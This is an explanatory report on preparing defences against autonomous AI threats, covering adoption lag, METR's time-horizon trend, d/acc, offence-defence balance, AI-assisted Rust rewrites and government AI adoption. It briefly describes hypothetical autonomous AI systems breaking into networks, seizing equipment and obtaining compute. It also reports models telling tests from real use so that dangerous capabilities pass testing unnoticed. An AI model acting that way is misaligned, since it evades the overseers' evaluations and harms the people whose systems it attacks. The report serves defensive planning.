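# Preparing AI Defences Before Autonomous Threats Appear

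## What is adoption lag, and why prepare before a threat appears?

Preparing AI defences means getting people, software and institutions ready to counter harmful AI systems before such systems are at large. The argument for starting early is that governments, companies and households take months or years to adopt new technology, while an AI system acting on its own could use its abilities from the day it had them. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to narrow that gap: faster adoption inside government, public programs to hire technical staff and obtain computing power, early access to the strongest AI models for people who defend computer networks, AI protection for power grids and hospitals, and a general preference for building defensive technology first. Critics answer that such programs may speed up the very capabilities they aim to counter, or put too much power in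 too few hands.

Adoption lag is the time between an AI capability becoming available and an organisation using it in its real work. An autonomous threat is an AI system that pursues harm by planning and acting over many steps with little or no human direction, such as one that breaks into one computer after another without anyone choosing the targets. Pre-positioning means putting defensive people, tools, computing power and agreements in place before the threat exists, as a health ministry stockpiles medicines before an epidemic.

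Part of the threat already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by a large international group of experts, cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to assist in cyberattacks. People direct the tools in those cases, whereas pre-positioning against an autonomous threat means preparing for attacks that AI systems carry out without human direction.

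### The stages of the lag

Suppose a regional hospital's security team wants an AI model to search its software for vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker can use. Someone on the team first has to learn, and believe, that a model can now do this. The hospital then has to buy access, which requires a budget line, a contract and perhaps a tender. Security and legal officers have to authorise the tool before it runs on real systems, because a program that can read patient records can also leak them. Engineers have to connect it to the hospital's data, some of which is in very old systems. Staff need training, mostly in telling real findings from false alarms. Finally, the hospital has to change its procedures. If it installs patches (the changes that remove vulnerabilities) once a month, finding flaws overnight achieves little until the schedule changes.

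Some of these steps can happen in parallel, but a refusal at the authorisation stage can force the whole effort to start again. Public bodies also have their own purchasing and security rules, which lengthen the wait.

An AI acting on its own would avoid most of this delay. It needs no purchase order, sign-off, staff training or new schedule, and nobody has to tell it about a new tool when the capability is already part of the system. It would still have to connect to data by getting into computers that other people guard, whereas the hospital already has lawful access to its own machines. It would also have to obtain compute, the processing power on which AI models run. Both take time and can leave traces.

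Defenders would be unwise to cut adoption lag to zero, because some of the delay comes from authorisation, which is meant to prevent harmful mistakes. A hospital that breaks its own appointment system while trying to protect it harms its patients, whereas an attacker loses nothing by breaking it. Anyone proposing faster adoption therefore has to distinguish useful checks from unnecessary delay.

### How far uptake has got

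The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function. In the latest results, 25.0% of US establishments do, and 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune). Firms have tended to underestimate their future use, and the current figure is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier. Adoption varies widely. Use exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms. Most workplaces with a staff of more than 250 expect to be using AI half a year from now, while growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten workers.

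Estimates of how many workers use AI depend heavily on how often a person must use it to count. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. A separate study by Gallup and two workforce organisations put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Estimates for firms also depend on whether each firm counts equally or in proportion to its workforce. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* puts AI use around the start of 2026 at 18% by the first measure and 32% by the second, though it is an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper and so a weak source for exact figures.

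The range is wider outside the United States. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, but that probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

None of these figures measures adoption lag, which is the time between the day a capability became available and the day an organisation put it to real use. Surveys of current use record neither date. A "yes" could come from a clinic where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or a bank that runs a model over all its network traffic, and from a firm using this month's model or last year's. Comparisons over time also require care, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, and Lichtenberg notes that earlier readings are not directly comparable.

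Kemp found that frequent users spend less time searching for information and writing, while most report no change in collaboration. This hints that AI has changed individual tasks but left the organisation's procedures, the last stage of the lag, mostly as they were. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), another Gallup analysis, found that users report gains in speed and creativity but are also more likely to have good jobs already, so people who have yet to start using AI may not all see the same gains.

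### What a delay costs

How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time according to the curve. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the 50% time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

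If the trend holds, a model that is *a* months old handles tasks 2^(−*a*/3.6) times as long as the newest model does.

| Age of the model in use | Doublings behind | Share of the newest model's task length | Task length, if the newest reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | about a third | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | about a tenth | 2.7 hours |
| 18 months | 5 | about a thirty-second | 50 minutes |

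By these figures, a defender who is a year and a half behind has a tool that can do an hour's work, while the attacker can do more than a day's.

The table is based on several assumptions, including that the defender's model is exactly as old as the adoption lag and the attacker's is the newest available. Either part could be wrong. A defender's subscription may update itself, and an autonomous threat might run on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that is less capable than the best models.

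The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put the twelve-month share between an eighth and a thirteenth. The absolute lengths are much less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March, put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test set had few very long tasks and often relied on guessed human times for them. An error that multiplies every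 model's horizon by the same factor cancels out of the shares, so the third column is more reliable than the fourth.

Task length is also not proportional to ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's earlier data on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

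METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, where a program can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can also check answers. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, with poorer results. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

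*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The measures were built in different ways, so the exact multiples matter less than the direction of the gap. An attacking system would also have to do messy real work, so if ability at such work grows more slowly than the METR trend, a defender who is a year late would be less than a factor of ten behind.

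Finally, the length of task a model can complete doesn't directly measure how well it can defend a system. Much protective work consists of short jobs repeated in many places, such as installing a patch on ten thousand machines, and an older model may be good enough for it. But defenders need more reliability than attackers do. A model that succeeds half the time would protect a hospital network poorly, yet it may be enough for an attacker who can retry, since five independent attempts at even odds give a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian treat repeated runs by one model on one task as correlated, which lowers the figure. The table is best read as a rough measure of how quickly a tool falls behind in the kind of work where AI is improving fastest.

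### Societal resilience

Besides better tools, preparation includes building societal resilience, which is a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess this resilience for AI, based on the study of natural disasters. It sorts a country's circumstances into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources available to absorb, respond to and recover from a shock in its immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk, such as training security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

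Nobody can observe these capacities directly, so the assessor picks measurable proxies. For cyberattacks, Gandhi and colleagues suggest the rate at which organisations install patches and the number of security professionals, which might be estimated from the number of people in the country who use GitHub, a code-sharing site. The patch rate comes close to measuring adoption lag, but the GitHub count is a much cruder proxy because most programmers are not defenders.

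When they applied the method to Australia, they did not give the country a score because there was no agreed level of resilience to compare it with and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They could still identify gaps, including in emergency medical stockpiles and the government's own security practices. The method also assesses resilience at only one point in time, and there is no settled way to weigh indicators against one another because so few AI shocks have happened.

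Evidence that resilience measures work is equally thin. Gandhi and colleagues say the evidence on whether technical and policy measures are effective is still emerging. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called global risk-management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

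### Acting early or waiting

Preparing early reduces the time an organisation is exposed to a threat. If it needs *L* months to bring a defence into real use (the adoption lag), and the first convincing sign of a threat comes *W* months before the threat can do serious damage, then waiting for the sign leaves it exposed for *L* − *W* months. With a lag of eighteen months and a warning of six, that is a year. Pre-positioning shortens *L*, while delaying the spread of a dangerous capability lengthens *W* by extending what some researchers call the adaptation buffer. *W* may be short, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could pass through testing unnoticed.

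The same ignorance is also an argument for waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm, but acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A defence designed for a threat nobody has seen may fit the wrong one and take up money and staff that could have been used elsewhere. The METR trend strengthens this argument, because a defensive tool may handle tasks only a tenth as long as one bought a year later.

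That last point is a reason not to buy tools early, but a much weaker reason to delay the slow stages around them. A contract that lets the hospital swap models will not be outdated in 3.6 months, and neither will an inventory of its machines or a rule about who may order an emergency patch at night. But these preparations still require a guess about the threat, since a government that expects attacks on computer networks will train different people from one that expects an engineered disease.

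## What is the argument for building defensive technology first?

A dangerous technology that is likely to arrive whatever anyone does will do less harm if the protection against it is already in place. A government that cannot predict the threat can still choose protections that work against many threats and are of little use to an attacker. Cleaner indoor air, for example, slows the spread of both natural and engineered flu.

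### From Bostrom to d/acc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought people probably could not stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had offensive ones.

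In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors turned the idea into a principle for research funders and governments called differential technology development. In their scheme, safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies make society harder to harm, and substitutes deliver the same benefit at lower risk. An air filter is a defensive technology, and a safer version of an old software library is a substitute.

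Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, added a political argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up all technology. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone won't lead to the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It covers four kinds of defence.

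| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Loss of infrastructure and supplies | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Disease, natural or engineered | Air filtering, cheap rapid tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks in which the attacker is obvious | Hardened operating systems, browsers that isolate the programs they run |
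| Information | Manipulation in which people dispute who the attacker is | Community Notes, which displays corrections that users across the political spectrum approve |

Buterin separates the last two rows because people generally agree that emptying someone else's digital wallet is theft, but disagree about which posts are misinformation.

### The case for decentralised protection

Buterin wants defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, and much of his reasoning is political. He argues that small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as the Swiss have done behind their mountains, and that the opposite happened on the open Eurasian steppe. Good defences also reduce the need for coercion. A government has less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and less reason to spy on everyone to catch a few hackers if computers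 are secure.

Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes the risks of dropping any one part of d/acc. Spreading technology widely without favouring defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as the protector and staying in power permanently. Centrally controlled defence fails when the central authority is the source of the danger or is wrong. One of Buterin's examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. A society that tries to slow technology down will lose ground to whoever cheats.

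The historical evidence is suggestive at best, because Buterin picked the cases. Some of his other examples count against decentralisation. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed on a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Buterin also concedes that avoiding central points of control makes it hard to earn money from a product, and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He proposes new ways of funding public goods, but these are still experimental.

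The wider argument assumes that some technologies favour defence more than others, that people can tell which ones do, and that deliberate effort can change the order in which they arrive.

### How the offence-defence balance shifts

Some technologies clearly favour defence, such as air filters, which are useless as weapons. Buterin admits that others are harder to classify and that a technology's role can change, but he sees this as a reason to apply the principle with care.

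Another difficulty is that the same technology can favour attackers or defenders, depending on how much of it there is. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^*N*.

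| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance, 10 flaws | Attacker's chance, 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 63% |

With ten flaws, better search tools for both sides make the defender's position worse until each side finds half the flaws, and better after that. With a thousand flaws, the defender sees almost no benefit until it finds nearly all of them. The model understates the defender's chances in one respect, because two sides using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But it also assumes that defenders patch flaws instantly, while a hospital might install patches only once a month.

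Nobody can call a flaw-finding tool "defensive" without knowing how good it is and how many flaws there are. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) adds that the balance between attack and defence also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. A tool that makes a large bank safer may not help a clinic with no security staff.

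### Predicting which side AI will help

Withers judges that AI has so far helped cyber defenders on balance. Software can watch a whole network day and night and respond at the speed of an automated attack. Defenders can also pool data on threats, which attackers often can't do because they work in secret. Withers then describes three developments that could reverse this, and says they get more space in the report because a reversal would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for one is stronger.

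The cost of running the best AI models can favour attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but each task given to the newest AI models costs money, and they do better the longer they run. Suppose a thorough AI examination of one program costs $1,000. A hospital group with 2,000 programs would pay $2 million to examine them all, while an attacker could pick twenty and pay $20,000. Withers notes that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so a year later the hospital group might pay $200,000 for the same work. By then, though, the attacker may be using a newer and more expensive model.

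Another is the automation of whole attacks. A sophisticated operation has usually taken months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. Human operators also have to send instructions to the software they have planted, and defenders can look for those messages. An AI system that could plan and adapt inside a network by itself would remove both constraints. When Withers wrote, models had only begun to show such abilities. METR's November 2026 update reports models completing day-long software tasks, which suggests that such a system is now much closer.

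The last is unreliability, which is a smaller problem for attackers who don't mind collateral damage.

Predictions in this field have a poor record. Many experts expected cyberattacks to play a decisive part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Withers describes their role as relatively modest. Defensive tools have also disappointed. In a 2024 pilot that Withers cites, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found that AI worked best as a supplement to existing flaw-finding tools, and that in some cases analysts spent substantial time learning to use it for negligible gain. Today's models are far stronger than those in the pilot, but the result shows that a general belief that AI helps defenders is weak evidence that a particular product will.

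Withers concludes that neither attackers nor defenders have a predetermined advantage, and that the advantage varies by tool and can be measured and shaped. This supports a more modest version of the premise. Nobody can say with confidence whether AI as a whole will favour defence, but people can often judge whether a narrow project will by asking what an attacker could do with the finished product.

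### Changing the order of arrival

Buterin uses environmental examples to argue that effort can steer technology. Treaties repaired the ozone layer, regulation and public pressure cleaned the air of many cities, and decades of concern about the climate helped make solar panels cheap. These examples support his claim, but in each case people were reacting to damage that had been visible for years. They are much weaker evidence that a society will fund protection before the damage appears, and with an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system, there may be no second chance to prepare.

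The other problem is that good defences might take decades to build. AI safety researchers argue that this is too long if AI systems with general human-level ability are three years away and far more capable ones another three, so governments must also slow the dangerous technologies down. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism he received.

Buterin replies that he would first make people legally liable for damage that AI does. This would include the owners of any equipment an AI system takes over, which would give a hospital or a laboratory a strong reason to secure its machines. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies each sign an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so nobody could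 quietly exempt a favoured user such as an army. This is an odd addition to a decentralised philosophy, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

He describes both measures as temporary. He reckons that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Recent evidence suggests that the interval could be shorter. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) analysed test results for over 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is low, and developers can tune models to do well on tests, so the result doesn't show that the model size needed for dangerous abilities is falling at the same rate. It does suggest that restrictions on large models extend the adaptation buffer for a limited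 time, and that defenders need to use that time to get protections installed.

### Rewriting old software

The clearest example of a defensive project is *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It would use AI to translate old software into a programming language that makes a large class of flaws almost impossible.

Much of the software that other programs rely on is written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory. For example, a program might set aside room for a name of 64 characters and then copy in whatever arrives over the network. If the programmer forgot to check the length and an attacker sends 200 characters, the last 136 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the location of the instructions the program will run next, so an attacker who chooses the characters carefully can take control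 of the program. In a related flaw, a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may already have put something else there.

Rust is a newer language designed to prevent such errors. Its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. The compiler also adds checks that stop the program before it can read or write past the end of a block of memory, so the 200-character name would cause a crash instead of a break-in. Programmers can bypass some of the rules in sections they mark as "unsafe", and mistakes there can reintroduce these errors.

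IFP cites estimates that memory errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. It proposes translating 100 million lines of code before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million over five years. The US government would pay $50–75 million and technology companies much of the rest. This would fund a temporary non-profit with tens of staff, who would look for widely used libraries that have too few maintainers but many automated tests. After an AI model had translated a library, the staff would check that the new version behaved like the old one, then persuade its users to switch.

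IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion, assuming that 0.5% of vulnerabilities are exploited, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. On those figures, the average flaw costs $24,000 in expected damage plus $3,000 in repairs. To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines of code. IFP doesn't state that density, and the total depends on it. The total also depends on the exploitation rate. If that were ten times lower, the savings would drop to about $400 million, which would still be four times the project's cost. The savings also depend on people installing the new versions. At 5% uptake, $2 billion becomes $100 million and the project only breaks even.

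Since IFP published the proposal, several projects have tried this kind of translation. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), a roundup on a programming blog, reports that AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. At that pace, translating 100 million lines would take under six years, and running several projects at once could make it much faster. Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle. But Bun had good automated tests and its old code was in the language Zig, so it is only a partial guide to translating neglected C libraries.

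Checking AI-translated code takes longer than producing it. *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how Google's security team used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library that handles GIF images, in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version ran as fast as the old one, but the translation needed continuing human oversight. The team used differential fuzzing, which feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to both versions and compares the outputs. This can reveal many mistakes but can't prove that there are none. When a Microsoft engineer set a goal of one million lines per engineer per month, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen called it dangerously naive in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*.

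Rewriting software in Rust can prevent memory errors but introduce other mistakes. The Linux distribution Ubuntu replaced its basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, with Rust versions. Botmonster Tech reports that an audit of the new code found no memory errors but 113 logic errors, which Rust's compiler doesn't catch. The delete command, for instance, could bypass the safeguard against erasing the whole system. In other cases, a program checked a file's location before acting on it, leaving a moment when an attacker could swap the file. The rewrite introduced mistakes that the old versions, in use for decades, didn't have. Because of such bugs, Ubuntu's developers held back three of the most important commands until October 2026.

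For software that is still growing, writing the new parts in Rust is cheaper than translating the old code and may be the better use of money. Google's Android system kept its old C and C++ and added about 5 million lines of Rust. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, and Google attributes the fall to new and actively developed code. The argument for translation is strongest for the libraries IFP has in mind, which hardly anyone is working on.

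Public funding so far is much smaller than IFP wants. The US defence research agency DARPA is developing automatic translation from C to Rust through its TRACTOR program. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports a $5 million award to a team from four universities. That money pays for research into methods. IEEE Spectrum lists finding the $100 million among The Great Refactor's remaining challenges.

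### Why an attacker gains little from a rewrite

A finished Rust library gives an attacker almost nothing to use. It contains no list of targets and no method of breaking in, and an attacker who installs it only makes their own computer safer. By comparing it with the old version, an attacker might still notice a flaw in the old one and use it against people who haven't switched. IFP also expects attackers to turn to other methods, such as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The AI models that do the translating are dual-use, and critics say that d/acc speeds up AI in general.

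Vulnerability finding is different because both defenders and attackers can use the results. If a report describes a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can use it to fix the flaw, but an attacker can use it to break in. The attacker can exploit the flaw immediately on any machine that is still exposed, while the defender benefits only after someone has written a patch and every user has installed it. This is one reason for differential access, which would give defenders the strongest search tools first. DARPA's *TRACTOR* page describes a consensus among software engineers that it is "not enough to rely on bug-finding tools", and that languages that prevent the flaws are preferable.

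In the model above, better search raises *p* for everyone, while a rewrite lowers *N*. Removing 70% of ten flaws leaves three. If each side finds half of them, the attacker's chance falls from 94% to 58%, even though neither side has become better at searching. With a thousand flaws, removing 70% leaves three hundred, and at the same level of search the attacker still gets in almost every time. Withers argues that complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible supply of vulnerabilities unless people fundamentally change how they develop it. Rewriting is one such change, but a large system would need others, and any new logic errors raise *N* again.

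Rewritten code also protects only the machines that install it. IFP acknowledges that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because its operators fear disrupting working systems. Their delay in adopting the new code starts once the translation is finished.

### Cleaner air and faster vaccines

Under Buterin's plan for biological defence, filters, ventilation and far-ultraviolet lamps would reduce the amount of virus in indoor air, and monitoring of sewage and public data would detect an outbreak early. Laboratories around the world would then make a vaccine from open-source instructions, and people could take it as a nasal spray within a month of the outbreak's start. That timeline is an aspiration; the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation. Buterin also backs Balvi, a fund that pays for this kind of work, so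 he isn't a neutral judge of the plan's prospects.

The main objection is that an attacker may be faster. Buterin himself wrote in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have the material shipped within five days. Turning that DNA into a working virus still takes skill and equipment, but an attacker can do this in secret over months, while the defender can respond only once somebody notices the outbreak. A vaccine then has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people, many of whom may refuse it. AI may speed up the design of both pathogens and vaccines, but it does much less to speed up trials and distribution, which only the defender needs.

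Clean air avoids this race because it works without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others and each round of infection takes five days. In the thirty days before even Buterin's fast vaccine arrived, new infections per round would grow about 240-fold. If we assume cleaner air halves transmission, they would grow less than fourfold. The real effect would depend on how much of the spread happens in treated buildings, and filters do nothing against a disease that spreads by touch or through food. Someone also has to fit them in schools, offices and trains before the outbreak begins, which is slow even when everyone agrees it is worth doing.

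## Should governments adopt AI faster?

Governments do much of the work of preparing a country, from fitting air filters in schools to securing public computer networks. Forethought, a research group that studies how society could prepare for very advanced AI, published Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* in 2025. Vaintrob argues that the US federal government needs to adopt AI sooner, because a government that falls far behind the companies it oversees won't be able to handle the crises AI may cause. Besides officials using chatbots, adoption could include a cybersecurity agency continuously testing important systems for vulnerabilities, or an export-control office automatically checking for violations.

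### The case for starting early

Vaintrob's most direct argument is that agencies can't build the capacity they need once a crisis has started. AI could make cyberattacks, epidemics or international conflicts develop faster than agencies can understand them, let alone respond. Regulators would also need new tools, such as ways to check a model's safety without exposing private data or to supervise AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves). Before agencies can use AI in these ways, they have to train staff, vet new recruits and change sensitive computer systems.

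Slow adoption could also weaken democratic institutions. Companies that use AI well may gain money and political influence, and officials who don't understand the technology will struggle to oversee them or to judge what the government is buying. Power could also shift within government. A department that uses AI much better than the others may take over more and more work because it can handle it, without a legislature deciding that it should. When Vaintrob wrote, the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, but historically for less than half of federal IT spending.

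Finally, an agency that moves slowly now may have to rush later. Suppose hackers break into a benefits agency, and the administration orders it to automate its network defences within a month. If the agency had already used AI for two years, it would know which suppliers are reliable and which databases an AI system must never change. Otherwise, it would have to learn this while the system was running. Vaintrob expects AI systems to be more powerful by then, and so more dangerous when they fail. Fewer companies may be selling them, which would leave the agency less room to negotiate.

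The paper also describes the dangers of adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might use them to subvert democratic decisions or access sensitive data. Officials might rely on an unreliable system where mistakes are catastrophic, such as in a military process that could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Even steady adoption could make officials so comfortable with automation that they rush to adopt more than they can safely manage.

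### Why agencies are slow

Most of the causes of slow adoption are older than AI. Government pays technical staff less than companies do and takes longer to hire them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) is a think-tank study based on official records and interviews with federal technologists. It counted 318 federal job listings in 2024 that mentioned AI skills, about 8% of all technical listings. From the start of 2025 to the study's publication in April 2026, it found only 160 listings for full-time roles that required AI expertise. The government was also cutting its workforce, and recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss.

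The shortage makes AI harder to buy as well as to build. Some officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals and that AI costs were hard to understand (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

Purchasing rules are written for products that stay the same after an agency buys them. Cloud services go through a security authorisation called FedRAMP, which relies on one large review at the start, and major changes to an agency's system typically trigger another assessment, but AI suppliers change their products constantly. Budgeting is even slower. It begins a year and a half before the financial year, and in that time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about five times on the METR trend. Officials therefore have to request money for tools that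 may be very different by the time the money arrives.

Old computer systems add to the delay. Vaintrob describes a plan for a seemingly simple tool to help staff navigate the main portal of the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. To build it, someone would have had to map every database and describe its columns by hand, which could have taken years.

Staff also have little reason to take risks. An official who tries a new tool may get the blame if it fails and gains little if it works. Several technologists told Brookings that it mattered a lot to have a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment. Legal duties can slow adoption too. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies need advance approval for many surveys and forms, which can take six to nine months. A team that wants to ask users for feedback on a public chatbot may have to wait that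 long. The law protects the public from needless forms, so repealing it would weaken that protection.

### Is the gap widening?

Vaintrob expects the gap between government and business to grow. The causes of delay will mostly persist, while companies that profit from AI gain money and expertise that make the next system easier to adopt. A fixed delay also matters more when the technology's progress is accelerating.

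On the METR trend, however, the newest model's task length stays at about ten times that of a year-old model. The difference in hours still grows, from about 24 hours when the best models reach 27-hour tasks to about 49 hours one doubling later. The ratio would grow only if the delay lengthened or AI progress accelerated further.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Each year most civilian agencies send the White House budget office a list of their "use cases", the separate purposes for which they use or plan to use AI. According to Brookings, the total rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. Brookings reports a 69% increase from 2024 to 2025, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105%, because they use different totals for 2024.

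A longer list doesn't necessarily mean more useful AI. The budget office clarified what agencies should report, which probably accounts for some of the growth, and a few agencies listed ordinary statistical software. Nearly 60% of uses with a listed stage were pilots or hadn't started, and the news site FedScoop reports that agencies had already retired about 9% of the total. Large agencies supplied 76% of the entries, and the eleven small agencies that took part listed 60 uses in total.

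Surveys of staff show a smaller gap than Vaintrob described. She writes that public-sector professionals report using AI less than most Americans do, but her evidence comes from surveys with different questions. In one, 12% of IT managers said their organisations had adopted generative AI. In the other, 28% of adults said they personally used it for work. Makridis gives a better comparison in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, using Gallup's survey of employees in the last quarter of 2025.

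| Share of employees who | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

The public sector here includes state and local government and has a larger share of office workers, who use AI more, so a comparison of similar jobs would probably put government further behind. Even so, individual officials seem to have nearly caught up. The larger difference is in whether their organisations have decided what AI is for. Vaintrob's argument depends mostly on that kind of adoption, because an official who drafts emails with a chatbot doesn't make the agency any better at detecting an attack.

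### Measures for speed, safety or both

Vaintrob thinks governments shouldn't simply ask whether to speed up or slow down AI adoption, because nobody can control adoption everywhere. She sorts individual measures by how they affect speed and safety.

Letting a security approval carry over from one agency to another could help both. If the Department of Energy has spent six months examining an AI product, the Treasury could start from those results and concentrate on its own risks, such as exposing taxpayers' records. But every agency relying on the review would inherit any mistake in it, so a shared review has to be more thorough than the separate ones it replaces.

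Vaintrob also recommends a clearer line between low-risk and high-risk uses, so that agencies don't treat a spell checker like a system that decides benefits. Recent changes show how redrawing that line can mainly serve to speed up adoption. In 2024 agencies had to report extra details about AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as the "principal basis" for such an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had since moved out of the stricter category, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Some of the 32 help sort threats at FBI field offices, where a person may still make every decision but the software can affect which threat they look at first.

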